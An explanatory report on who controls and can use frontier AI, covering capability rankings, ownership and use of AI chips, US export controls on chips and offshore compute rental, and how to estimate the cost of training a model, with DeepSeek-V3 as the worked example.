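# Who controls frontier AI and who can use it: how to assess compute, skills, open models and business models

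## What controlling and having access to frontier AI mean

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those that power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models write text and software, analyse images and data, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Few organisations can build them, and the many more that use them mostly pay the builders for access. Controlling frontier AI means having the final say over whether a model is built, where it runs and who may use it. Having access means being able to use a model, usually on terms set by someone else.

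### Which models count as frontier

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, used an official definition of frontier models in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). It defines them as highly capable general-purpose models that are good at many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), also from GO-Science, defines two related terms. A foundation model is one that developers can adapt to many tasks, and generative AI is AI that creates content such as text or images. Unlike these terms, which describe what a model is or does, "frontier" describes how it ranks against other models, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing.

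Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) tends to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score close to full marks and the benchmark can no longer rank them. Epoch therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assigns each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and expects a model with index value C to score 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))) on it, so a model whose index value equals the difficulty gets half marks. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, Epoch can estimate every benchmark's difficulty and every model's index value together, even for models from different years that have no benchmark in common.

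Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, putting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a ten-point gain should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. Since September 2024, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year.

At that pace, a lead rarely lasts long. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder, in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (2026), reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

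The autumn of 2026 provides an example. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) called its "new frontier model". Even that day, it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 62 points to 65 on a different combined index, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of AI models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was just behind at 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had come out only in September, but by November a cheaper OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, roughly matched it with a score of 57, at $1.01 per test task against $6.24.

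So the frontier is a group of models, and someone has to decide how wide the group is. The official definition gives no margin. In Epoch's table of models up to mid-June 2026, the highest score was 161.3, for GPT-5.5 Pro. Everything within five points of it, a little over four months of progress at the recent pace, came from OpenAI or Anthropic. A margin of seven points brings in Google and Meta, and a margin of ten brings in three Chinese developers, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot. Small gaps deserve little weight in any case. Claude Fable 5 stood at 161.0, and Epoch's uncertainty ranges for it and for GPT-5.5 Pro, each about eleven points wide, overlap almost completely. (Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a later change of method that puts these ranges on a firmer statistical footing.)

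The index has other weaknesses as a guide to who is in the group. Developers can tune a model to do well on well-known benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that the makers of freely downloadable models do this more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind than their scores suggest. A highly specialised model can get a low score and still be excellent in its own domain. Epoch also needs at least four benchmark results to rate a model, so a model that a developer keeps to itself will usually be missing. The table lists one such system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, as unreleased and gives it no score. A public ranking can therefore show which known models lead, but it can't rule out a stronger one inside a laboratory. Google DeepMind, whose models Epoch ranks, also funded the paper that sets out the method, and some of its researchers helped to write it, which raises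 a probably minor question about independence. Epoch keeps full rights over the index.

### Five positions around a model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a web of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, using huge quantities of text and other data, until the network produces useful output. The trained weights are stored in computer files, and anyone who has the files and enough hardware can run the model. Running it to answer requests is called inference. Training is concentrated in a limited period, while inference continues for as long as anybody uses the model, and each request takes some computing power, or "compute".

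A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights. Outsiders use it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model that someone else runs. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private.

In practice, access has more than two grades. Epoch labels some open-weight models "unrestricted" and others "restricted use", because a licence can limit what people do with files they already have. It labelled xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta "hosted access (no API)", meaning people could use the model on xAI's own site but could not build it into their software.

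Much confusion about who "has" frontier AI comes from running together five positions that an actor can hold:

- Owning the chips. The owner of a data centre decides who may train or run models on its machines, and at what price. A small group of very large companies owns most AI chips.
- Training the model. The developer decides what the model can do and what it refuses to do, and whether anyone outside will ever see it.
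- Holding the weights. The holder can copy the model, alter it and run it on any sufficient hardware.
- Running the service. The operator sets prices, checks who its customers are, can monitor what they ask, and can suspend them.
- Using the service. The user gets the output and can build products on it, for as long as the operator keeps answering.

One company can hold all five positions. Google comes close, since it designs AI chips, owns the data centres, trains Gemini, keeps the weights and sells the service, and its own staff use it. More often, the positions are divided among several parties.

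Anthropic, the developer of Claude, rents much of its computing power from cloud companies, including Amazon and Google. It trains the models and keeps them closed. It sells access both directly and through Amazon Bedrock, a service on which Amazon's cloud customers can choose among models from many developers. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, noted that Claude Opus 4.7 was generally available there by late April 2026. An insurer that builds a claims-handling tool on Claude through Bedrock is only a user. Amazon owns the machines and runs the service, and its machines must hold a copy of the model's weights to perform inference. Amazon may use that copy only as its agreement with Anthropic allows. Anthropic therefore controls the model but depends on Amazon for computing power and a channel to customers.

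The developer of an open-weight model has less control over who can use it. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 and published the weights, which anyone can download. Epoch's table includes a version hosted by Fireworks, an American company that runs the model from its own copy of the weights. Moonshot cannot turn that copy off.

"Access" can therefore mean very different things. The insurer on Bedrock may be using a stronger model than a university that runs Kimi K2.5 on its own machines, but the university can inspect its model, retrain it and keep it unchanged for years. Which is better placed depends on whether capability today or security of supply matters more.

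### What decides who holds which position

GO-Science made an early official attempt to list the causes. Between April and September 2023 it consulted more than 50 experts and reviewed the literature, and it published the result that October, ahead of the international AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November. The office wrote that who builds, controls and can access future frontier AI depends on several related uncertainties:

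- how much compute and training data are available, and how well the compute performs;
- how many people have AI skills and where they are, along with public attitudes to AI;
- whether open-source models are available, and whether smaller players can find new solutions, for example breakthroughs that deliver new capabilities with less compute;
- which business models for deploying AI succeed, how reliable, effective and secure they are, and whether they need ever more advanced AI;
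- what future regulation does;
- how far AI becomes connected to other emerging technologies, such as quantum computing and neuromorphic computing (chips that imitate the workings of the brain).

The office uses "open-source" to mean roughly what "open-weight" means here, and gives the example of Llama 2, whose weights Meta released for download. Its list has no separate entry for money, but the office says a frontier developer needs funding as well as skills, data and compute.

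GO-Science singled out compute and data as particularly important. The supply chain for advanced chips was highly concentrated and open to disruption, and a shock could hold back both the training and the use of models. GO-Science also cited an estimate that demand for high-quality text would exceed supply by 2026, and noted that unresolved copyright cases might reduce the supply further. Large stocks of non-text data, and synthetic data generated by models, could help offset the shortage. The experts did not expect compute or data to limit the next generation of models, but they thought both could do so over a longer period.

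GO-Science judged it "highly likely" that a few companies would develop the frontier models, and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. It thought a few more companies with talent and large research budgets, possibly including Amazon and Apple, were likely to join them within 18 months (by about April 2025). It expected universities to remain well behind because the cost of training a leading model would keep rising as models grew. Even running or adapting an open model took more compute than an average academic group had. Start-ups without competitive funding faced the same obstacle, although some planned to pool their compute and others had raised notable sums.

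The office thought it almost certain that open models would keep improving, but the balance of opinion among its experts was that they would not catch up with the leading laboratories. It recorded two reasons for caution about that view. Meta had the resources to compete at the front and was still releasing its models openly, and a method that gave similar performance with much less compute could change the position of everyone outside the leading group. The paper gives no count of how many experts held each view, and some of those the office consulted worked at frontier laboratories, so "balance of opinion" is best read as the office's summary of many conversations.

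GO-Science declined to forecast the longer term. *AI 2030 Scenarios* repeats the expectation that a few large technology companies would dominate for some years, and adds that there was more potential for a shift later. It describes five possible scenarios for 2030 and scores each from 1 to 5 on several scales, including access. Two score 5 for access and the other three score 1. In one scenario with the most capable models, powerful open models spread quickly and cause serious harm, and access scores 5. In another, the most capable systems stay under tight control while the economy comes to depend on them, and access scores 1. GO-Science thus treated how capable models become and who can use them as separate uncertainties.

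### Three questions to ask of any actor

An official or a buyer usually needs to know how much control over frontier AI, or access to it, one particular actor has, such as a ministry, a foreign laboratory or a supplier, rather than who controls frontier AI in general. Three questions cover most of what they need to find out.

To build a frontier model, an actor needs money, data, people and the use of a very large number of chips for some months. It does not need to own the chips, and Anthropic can build a frontier model on rented machines. The insurer cannot build one, and a contract with Anthropic or Amazon would not help it do so.

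An actor's ability to run a frontier model without permission depends mostly on having the weights, and then on having the hardware. An actor that has downloaded a model and has its own machines can run it even if the developer now objects, but assessors must check separately whether the model is good enough to count as frontier at the time. A customer with only an API key needs the supplier's consent to run any model, however good it is.

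Both Amazon and Anthropic could cut off the insurer's access, Amazon by closing its account and Anthropic by withdrawing the model from Bedrock. The companies that rent chips to Anthropic could cut off Anthropic's access, as could any government with authority over them or over Anthropic. Nobody can recall the files from the university that runs Kimi K2.5 on its own servers. But Moonshot could decline to publish the weights of its next model, and a chip maker or a government could stop the university from buying the machines to run it.

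## Counting who owns and who uses the computing power

Developers train and run frontier models on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Chips of different generations differ so much in speed that a plain count is misleading, so Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents. The H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022, can do up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and a chip with twice that peak speed counts as two H100-equivalents. The unit ignores differences in memory and software, and Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where raw speed is usually the limit. Inference, which means running a trained model, often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can do quite different amounts of inference.

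### Estimating who owns the chips

Nobody publishes a register of chip owners, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mainly from revenue and average prices, and then divides the total among the buyers.

Chips that a company designs for itself are easy to assign to an owner. Epoch assigns all of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) to Google and all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and it assigns the Ascend chips of Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the world's AI compute, are harder to assign. Nvidia tells investors that its largest four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't say how much each one buys, so Epoch relies on outside analysts for that. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta for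 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google's parent company, Alphabet, for 5.6%. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, more than twice as many as Meta.

Epoch then checks the split against the customers' reported spending on buildings and equipment. By the analysts' figures, Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales. If that share had held in 2025, Meta would have spent a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia's chips in a year when it was spending heavily on AI, so Epoch raised the share to about 13%.

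Adjustments like this are sensible, but they are judgements, and some rest on little evidence. Epoch had only one estimate for Oracle in 2024. The spending check works poorly for Google, which spends money on its own chips as well as Nvidia's, and for Amazon, whose capital budget includes warehouses. Most of the analysts' figures also predate 2025, when Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power as the year before.

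Epoch AI finds that five American hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their combined share is more certain than the split between them, because mistakenly counting some of Amazon's compute as Oracle's would not change the total. Google alone held about a quarter of the world's AI compute, or 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google's own TPU chips supplied almost 4 million of those, within a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

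Chinese companies together held just over 5%, a falling share and less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. Epoch leaves out chips smuggled into China. It cites an estimate by the researchers Grunewald and Fist of more than 100,000 in 2024, and doubts that smuggling could supply the millions needed to close much of the gap. It counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad under their owners' names.

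### Estimating who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in a count of owners, because they rent nearly all their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025. Each estimate has a range that Epoch thinks is 90% likely to contain the true figure.

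| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that some intervals are wider than others because the kind of evidence varies by company. SpaceXAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, ran mostly on two data centres in Memphis whose size Epoch knows well. Google and Meta don't disclose how they divide their chips between their frontier laboratories and other work, such as choosing advertisements and ranking posts. Epoch estimates that Meta's laboratory uses between 33% and 80% of Meta's own chips, and acknowledges that this range is rough.

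The main evidence for Anthropic's capacity is a leaked memo from a competitor, OpenAI, to its investors. The memo put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts (GW), about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, though OpenAI had some reason to skew the figure. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's. Late growth or cheaper chips could explain why the two ratios differ, but Epoch doesn't establish the cause. A single Amazon site in Indiana helps set a lower limit on the estimate. It held about 470,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium chips, and Amazon reportedly built it for Anthropic.

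The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are also not fully comparable. Epoch's figure for OpenAI leaves out the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. Anthropic's figure includes the equivalent machines at its cloud partners because Anthropic pays for them.

### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over several years, and it gave the figures as electric power. To convert power into chips, Epoch assumes that OpenAI added the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling about three months earlier, to allow time for installation. An H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, draws about 2,090 watts but has the peak speed of 2.53 H100s, so it uses about 830 watts per H100-equivalent.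 The last column below shows OpenAI's power divided by Epoch's results.

| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1,940 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1,550 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 1,090 |

OpenAI's power supply grew about 9.5-fold in two years, and its computing power grew about 17-fold. Electrical power per unit of computing power fell by 44% as newer chips made up a larger share of the total, so comparing two developers by gigawatts alone underrates the one with the newer chips. Epoch inferred this fall from Nvidia's sales without inspecting OpenAI's machines, and the fall would have been smaller for a laboratory that got its new chips late.

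OpenAI's cloud bill provides a check on the estimates from power. The 2025 bill implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the rental prices of the time, very close to the power figure. The 2024 bill implies 506,000, about a third more than the power figure. The billing figures imply that OpenAI's compute grew 3.2-fold in 2025, barely faster than the world's stock, which tripled. The power figures imply 4.5-fold growth. Epoch prefers the power figures because they describe a particular date, whereas turning a year's bill into a December figure requires guessing how spending rose during the year. That seems right, but a growth rate calculated from two such estimates is still less reliable than the level at the end of 2025.

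### What share of the world's compute the laboratories use

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025 the chip makers had sold about 20 million, but some of those were still in crates or half-built data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The laboratories' share is then:

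- 6.1 ÷ 20 = 31%, if every chip sold was already running;
- 6.1 ÷ 16 = 38%, with a delay of one quarter;
- 6.1 ÷ 12 = 51%, with a delay of two quarters.

Whether the five laboratories used less than half of the world's AI compute therefore depends on how long installation is assumed to take. This simple division slightly overstates that dependence, because Epoch's medians for DeepMind and Meta already allow for a delay of about one quarter. With a delay of two quarters, DeepMind and Meta would both have had fewer chips running, and Epoch's inputs would give the five about 5.6 million, or 47% of 12 million. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, which favours the shorter delays. But Nvidia may record a sale before a cloud company receives the machine, which would make the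 delay longer. The five probably used less than half, though several of the medians could be too low at once.

The rest of the world's chips were also in use. Epoch suggests they may have been used by smaller developers, by companies running open-weight models, and for systems that recommend videos or generate images, among other uses.

### Why owners and users differ

Google is the clearest case of an owner that doesn't use most of its chips for its frontier laboratory. Epoch estimates that about 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Alphabet's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud, which rents out machines and sells access to models, including Gemini, to business customers. The other half supports search, advertising and maps as well as DeepMind's research. Epoch guesses that DeepMind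 accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half. That averages to 46% of the running chips, or the 1.6 million in the table. Although Google owns more chips than any other company, DeepMind may have had less computing power than OpenAI, which owned almost none. But Google can give DeepMind a larger share as its contracts with customers end, while OpenAI has to find someone willing to rent to it.

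Sometimes the owner rents its computing power to a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of xAI's two Memphis data centres, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of Colossus 2. Epoch puts the price at up to $15 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025. The table of December 2025 predates the deal, which moved roughly half of xAI's computing power to Anthropic, although xAI was also planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 is still listed under SpaceX when counting by owner, but under Anthropic when counting by user. Neither count includes the terms of the lease, such as how much notice xAI would have to give to take the building back, which anyone assessing Anthropic's position would need to ask about.

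### How long the largest tenants can keep growing

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, if 16 million H100-equivalents were running. Epoch calculated that if they began with 20%, and each year their compute quadrupled while the world's stock tripled, their share would grow by a third annually. It would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% in just under five.

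Fourfold growth is a reasonable assumption by the standard of 2025, when the two companies went from about 0.6 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI told a court that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its spending in 2025. GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% by May, and Epoch considers demand from the two companies the most likely cause.

The obstacle is the cost of building data centres fast enough. Microsoft invested about $110 billion in buildings and equipment in 2025, Google about $90 billion and Meta $72 billion. Amazon spent more than any of them, though partly on warehouses. The hyperscalers had been raising this spending by about 70% a year, and their guidance for 2026 pointed to a similar rise. In May, Epoch expected global capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1% of world output. It also found that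 such spending was taking up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits.

The two laboratories can grow faster than the industry as long as they can take a larger share of what others build. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry does. Epoch calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even with chips getting cheaper. It thinks spending could grow that fast from a base of $1 trillion only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. If spending stopped growing, it would still add chips to the stock for years. The five-year projection suggests that fourfold growth, the tripling of the world's stock, or both must end around the turn of the decade.

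### Who can refuse supply

A buyer with enough money still needs a company willing to sell it chips. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents in Epoch's count, so its refusal to sell would hurt almost any buyer, though some could manage with other chips. Google and Amazon rent out chips of their own design, AMD sells a competing GPU, and Anthropic already runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. A buyer without Anthropic's engineers would find it harder to adapt its software to a different chip.

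Switching chip designers does little to reduce the dependence on Taiwan, because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the leading AI chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. No other manufacturer could quickly take over that volume. Even Google has to compete for supply. Epoch cites one industry analyst who claims a shortage of its own TPUs forced Google to buy Nvidia chips in large quantities. TSMC buys its most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes them.

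AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips mounted beside the processor. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. If one of them refused to sell, buyers would face shortages and higher prices, but supply would not stop completely.

OpenAI's 1.9 GW of electricity would supply about 1.5 million average American homes. A local utility or planning authority can delay or block a data centre of that size, but only in its own area, so a well-funded developer can look for another site.

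Governments can intervene at each of these points. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have authority over their own exporters. The United States claims jurisdiction over many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, so it can also hold up a company in one foreign country by regulating its supplier in another. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, set checks for chip manufacturers and for the firms that package and test chips, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Manufacturers must presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they can show otherwise or its designer has approved or authorised status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that since November 2026 a designer based in Israel cannot qualify as authorised.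 Unless such a designer already has approved status, a Taiwanese factory needs an American licence to hand over the designer's chips.

### What American export controls restrict

Under export controls, a company needs a license from BIS to send a listed item to a listed country or customer, and BIS can refuse. BIS introduced the controls on AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023. They also cover chipmaking equipment because the aim, according to BIS, is to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips.

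Over the following years, BIS closed several loopholes. Since November 2023, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if its data centre is in a third country. BIS repeated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026). In December 2024, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and claimed authority over more goods made outside the United States.

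The US has also loosened some controls. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of some models. That May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased restrictions on selling certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, which is more capable than the H100. BIS had refused licences for these sales by default, but it now considers each application on its merits. By April, Nvidia was preparing to export the H200 to China.

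Chinese companies had still been able to rent computing power abroad, including in some South-east Asian countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese developer train models on them over the internet, without any chip going to China or to a Chinese company.

### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's rule against offshore rental of computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule to stop companies from getting round existing controls through data centres in third countries. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argued that it would help protect America's lead (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

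A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and it also covers companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. OpenAI was using about 2,300 times as much at the end of 2025. A Chinese developer can still rent enough computing power below the threshold for experiments and small models, but far less than leading American developers use for a flagship model.

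The rule's drafters tried to anticipate evasion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count as one if they share work over a network, so a company cannot avoid the rule by splitting a contract among linked sites. The rule also covers a middleman who trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that an owner needs permission to start using existing chips, even ones installed years ago, to serve restricted customers. The rule exempts recommendation systems that only suggest products or posts, as Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens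 Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reported, but not systems that generate content.

Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, whoever the data centre's customers are. American-owned recipients are exempt if they report monthly. An American hyperscaler can keep building in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor needs Washington's permission, so the rule may raise the hyperscalers' share of the world's chips. Nvidia responded quickly by telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries, the Financial Times reported on 26 November.

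Parts of the rule could still change, as BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS will decide case by case, so whether the rule amounts to a ban will depend on those decisions.

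### The reported effect on Chinese developers

In late November, Reuters reported delays at two Chinese developers, in an article The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the new restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

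The rule had been in force for only about a week, so it can explain little of the delay up to that point. Reuters' source blamed part of the delay on American companies' safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, citing Reuters, attributed the delay to reduced access to chips, a stronger claim than Reuters made. Zhipu still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same week.

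Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, is more exposed, because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers providers abroad. Reuters' sources said the company expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. They also said that rented capacity inside China could not make up the difference. Moonshot had reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and was looking for capacity in Europe, although the American rule applies there too. All of this comes from unnamed sources, and neither company commented. Bloomberg found that Asian data centres now have spare capacity, as Tom's Hardware relayed, and this is independent evidence that the rule had an immediate effect.

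Safeguards against distillation and the loss of rented chips affect different stages of training, according to a written response from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The safeguards mostly affect the later stages, in which developers refine an existing model, so they slow down intermediate releases. The loss of chips affects pretraining, the long initial run that a new flagship needs. If Chan is right, most of the rule's effect will not appear until the 2027 flagships are due.

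### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics argue that export controls give Chinese developers a reason to buy Chinese chips, which gives Chinese chipmakers the customers and practice they need to catch up. Some evidence supports this. Epoch found in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed, after tighter controls halted official Nvidia exports. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, is moving its software from Nvidia's programming system to Huawei's. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. It might not be considering this if it could still rent Nvidia chips.

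But while Huawei was gaining on Nvidia in the Chinese market, China's share of the world's AI compute was falling. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT has half the memory of Nvidia's Rubin R200 and about a fifth of the memory bandwidth. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. The controls on memory and chipmaking equipment are partly meant to prolong that shortage, so the objection is strongest against a policy that blocks chip sales but allows sales of the tools to make them. China was also subsidising its chip industry well before 2022, and nobody can observe how fast the industry would have grown without the controls.

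Both effects can be real, on different timescales. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term and China's dependence on foreign suppliers to shrink later. Triolo calls 2027 critical because it should become clear that year whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs without breaking down. The result to watch for is a Chinese model that was trained entirely on domestic chips and comes close to the best American models of its day.

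## Costing the training of a frontier model

Few developers publish what a model cost to train, so outsiders estimate it from the size of the model, the amount of data it was trained on and the price of chip time. This method works fairly well for a single training run, but the total cost of developing a model is usually several times higher.

### From a model's size to a price

The first step is to estimate the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the run. A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (another name for a weight) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The full calculation is:

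- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens;
- chip-hours = training compute ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600);
- cost = chip-hours × hourly price.

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main part of training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Those two ranges alone allow an almost fivefold difference in the estimated cost.

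DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a convenient example because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the inputs. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The formula uses the 37 billion figure, because using all 671 billion would overstate the compute 18-fold. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

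DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed (989 trillion 16-bit operations a second) but slower links between chips. Using Denain and Wu's ranges, an outsider would estimate 2.6 to 6.2 million chip-hours and a cost of $4 million to $18 million. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives $5.576 million. The implied utilisation is about 35%, at the top of the range, but the figure is believable because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, which the chip can handle twice as fast.

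### How readers misread the DeepSeek figure

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is the rental value of one successful training run. DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. Many readers still took it as the price of building a competitor to the leading American models. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, compares $5–6 million for DeepSeek with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o without mentioning the exclusions.

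DeepSeek's training run was cheap even on a fairer comparison. Epoch AI assumes that training GPT-4o took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, that would have cost between $16 million and $81 million, or 3 to 15 times as much as DeepSeek's run.

But a newcomer with $5.6 million could not have repeated the result in 2024. It would not have known which design to train, whereas DeepSeek had already tested the main parts on an earlier model. DeepSeek-V3 also learned some of its reasoning from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, and the $5.6 million doesn't include training that model. The newcomer would also have needed someone to rent it 2,048 chips for two months. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion. At that price per chip, buying 2,048 would have cost roughly $60 million to $100 million.

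### Experiments, failed runs and staff

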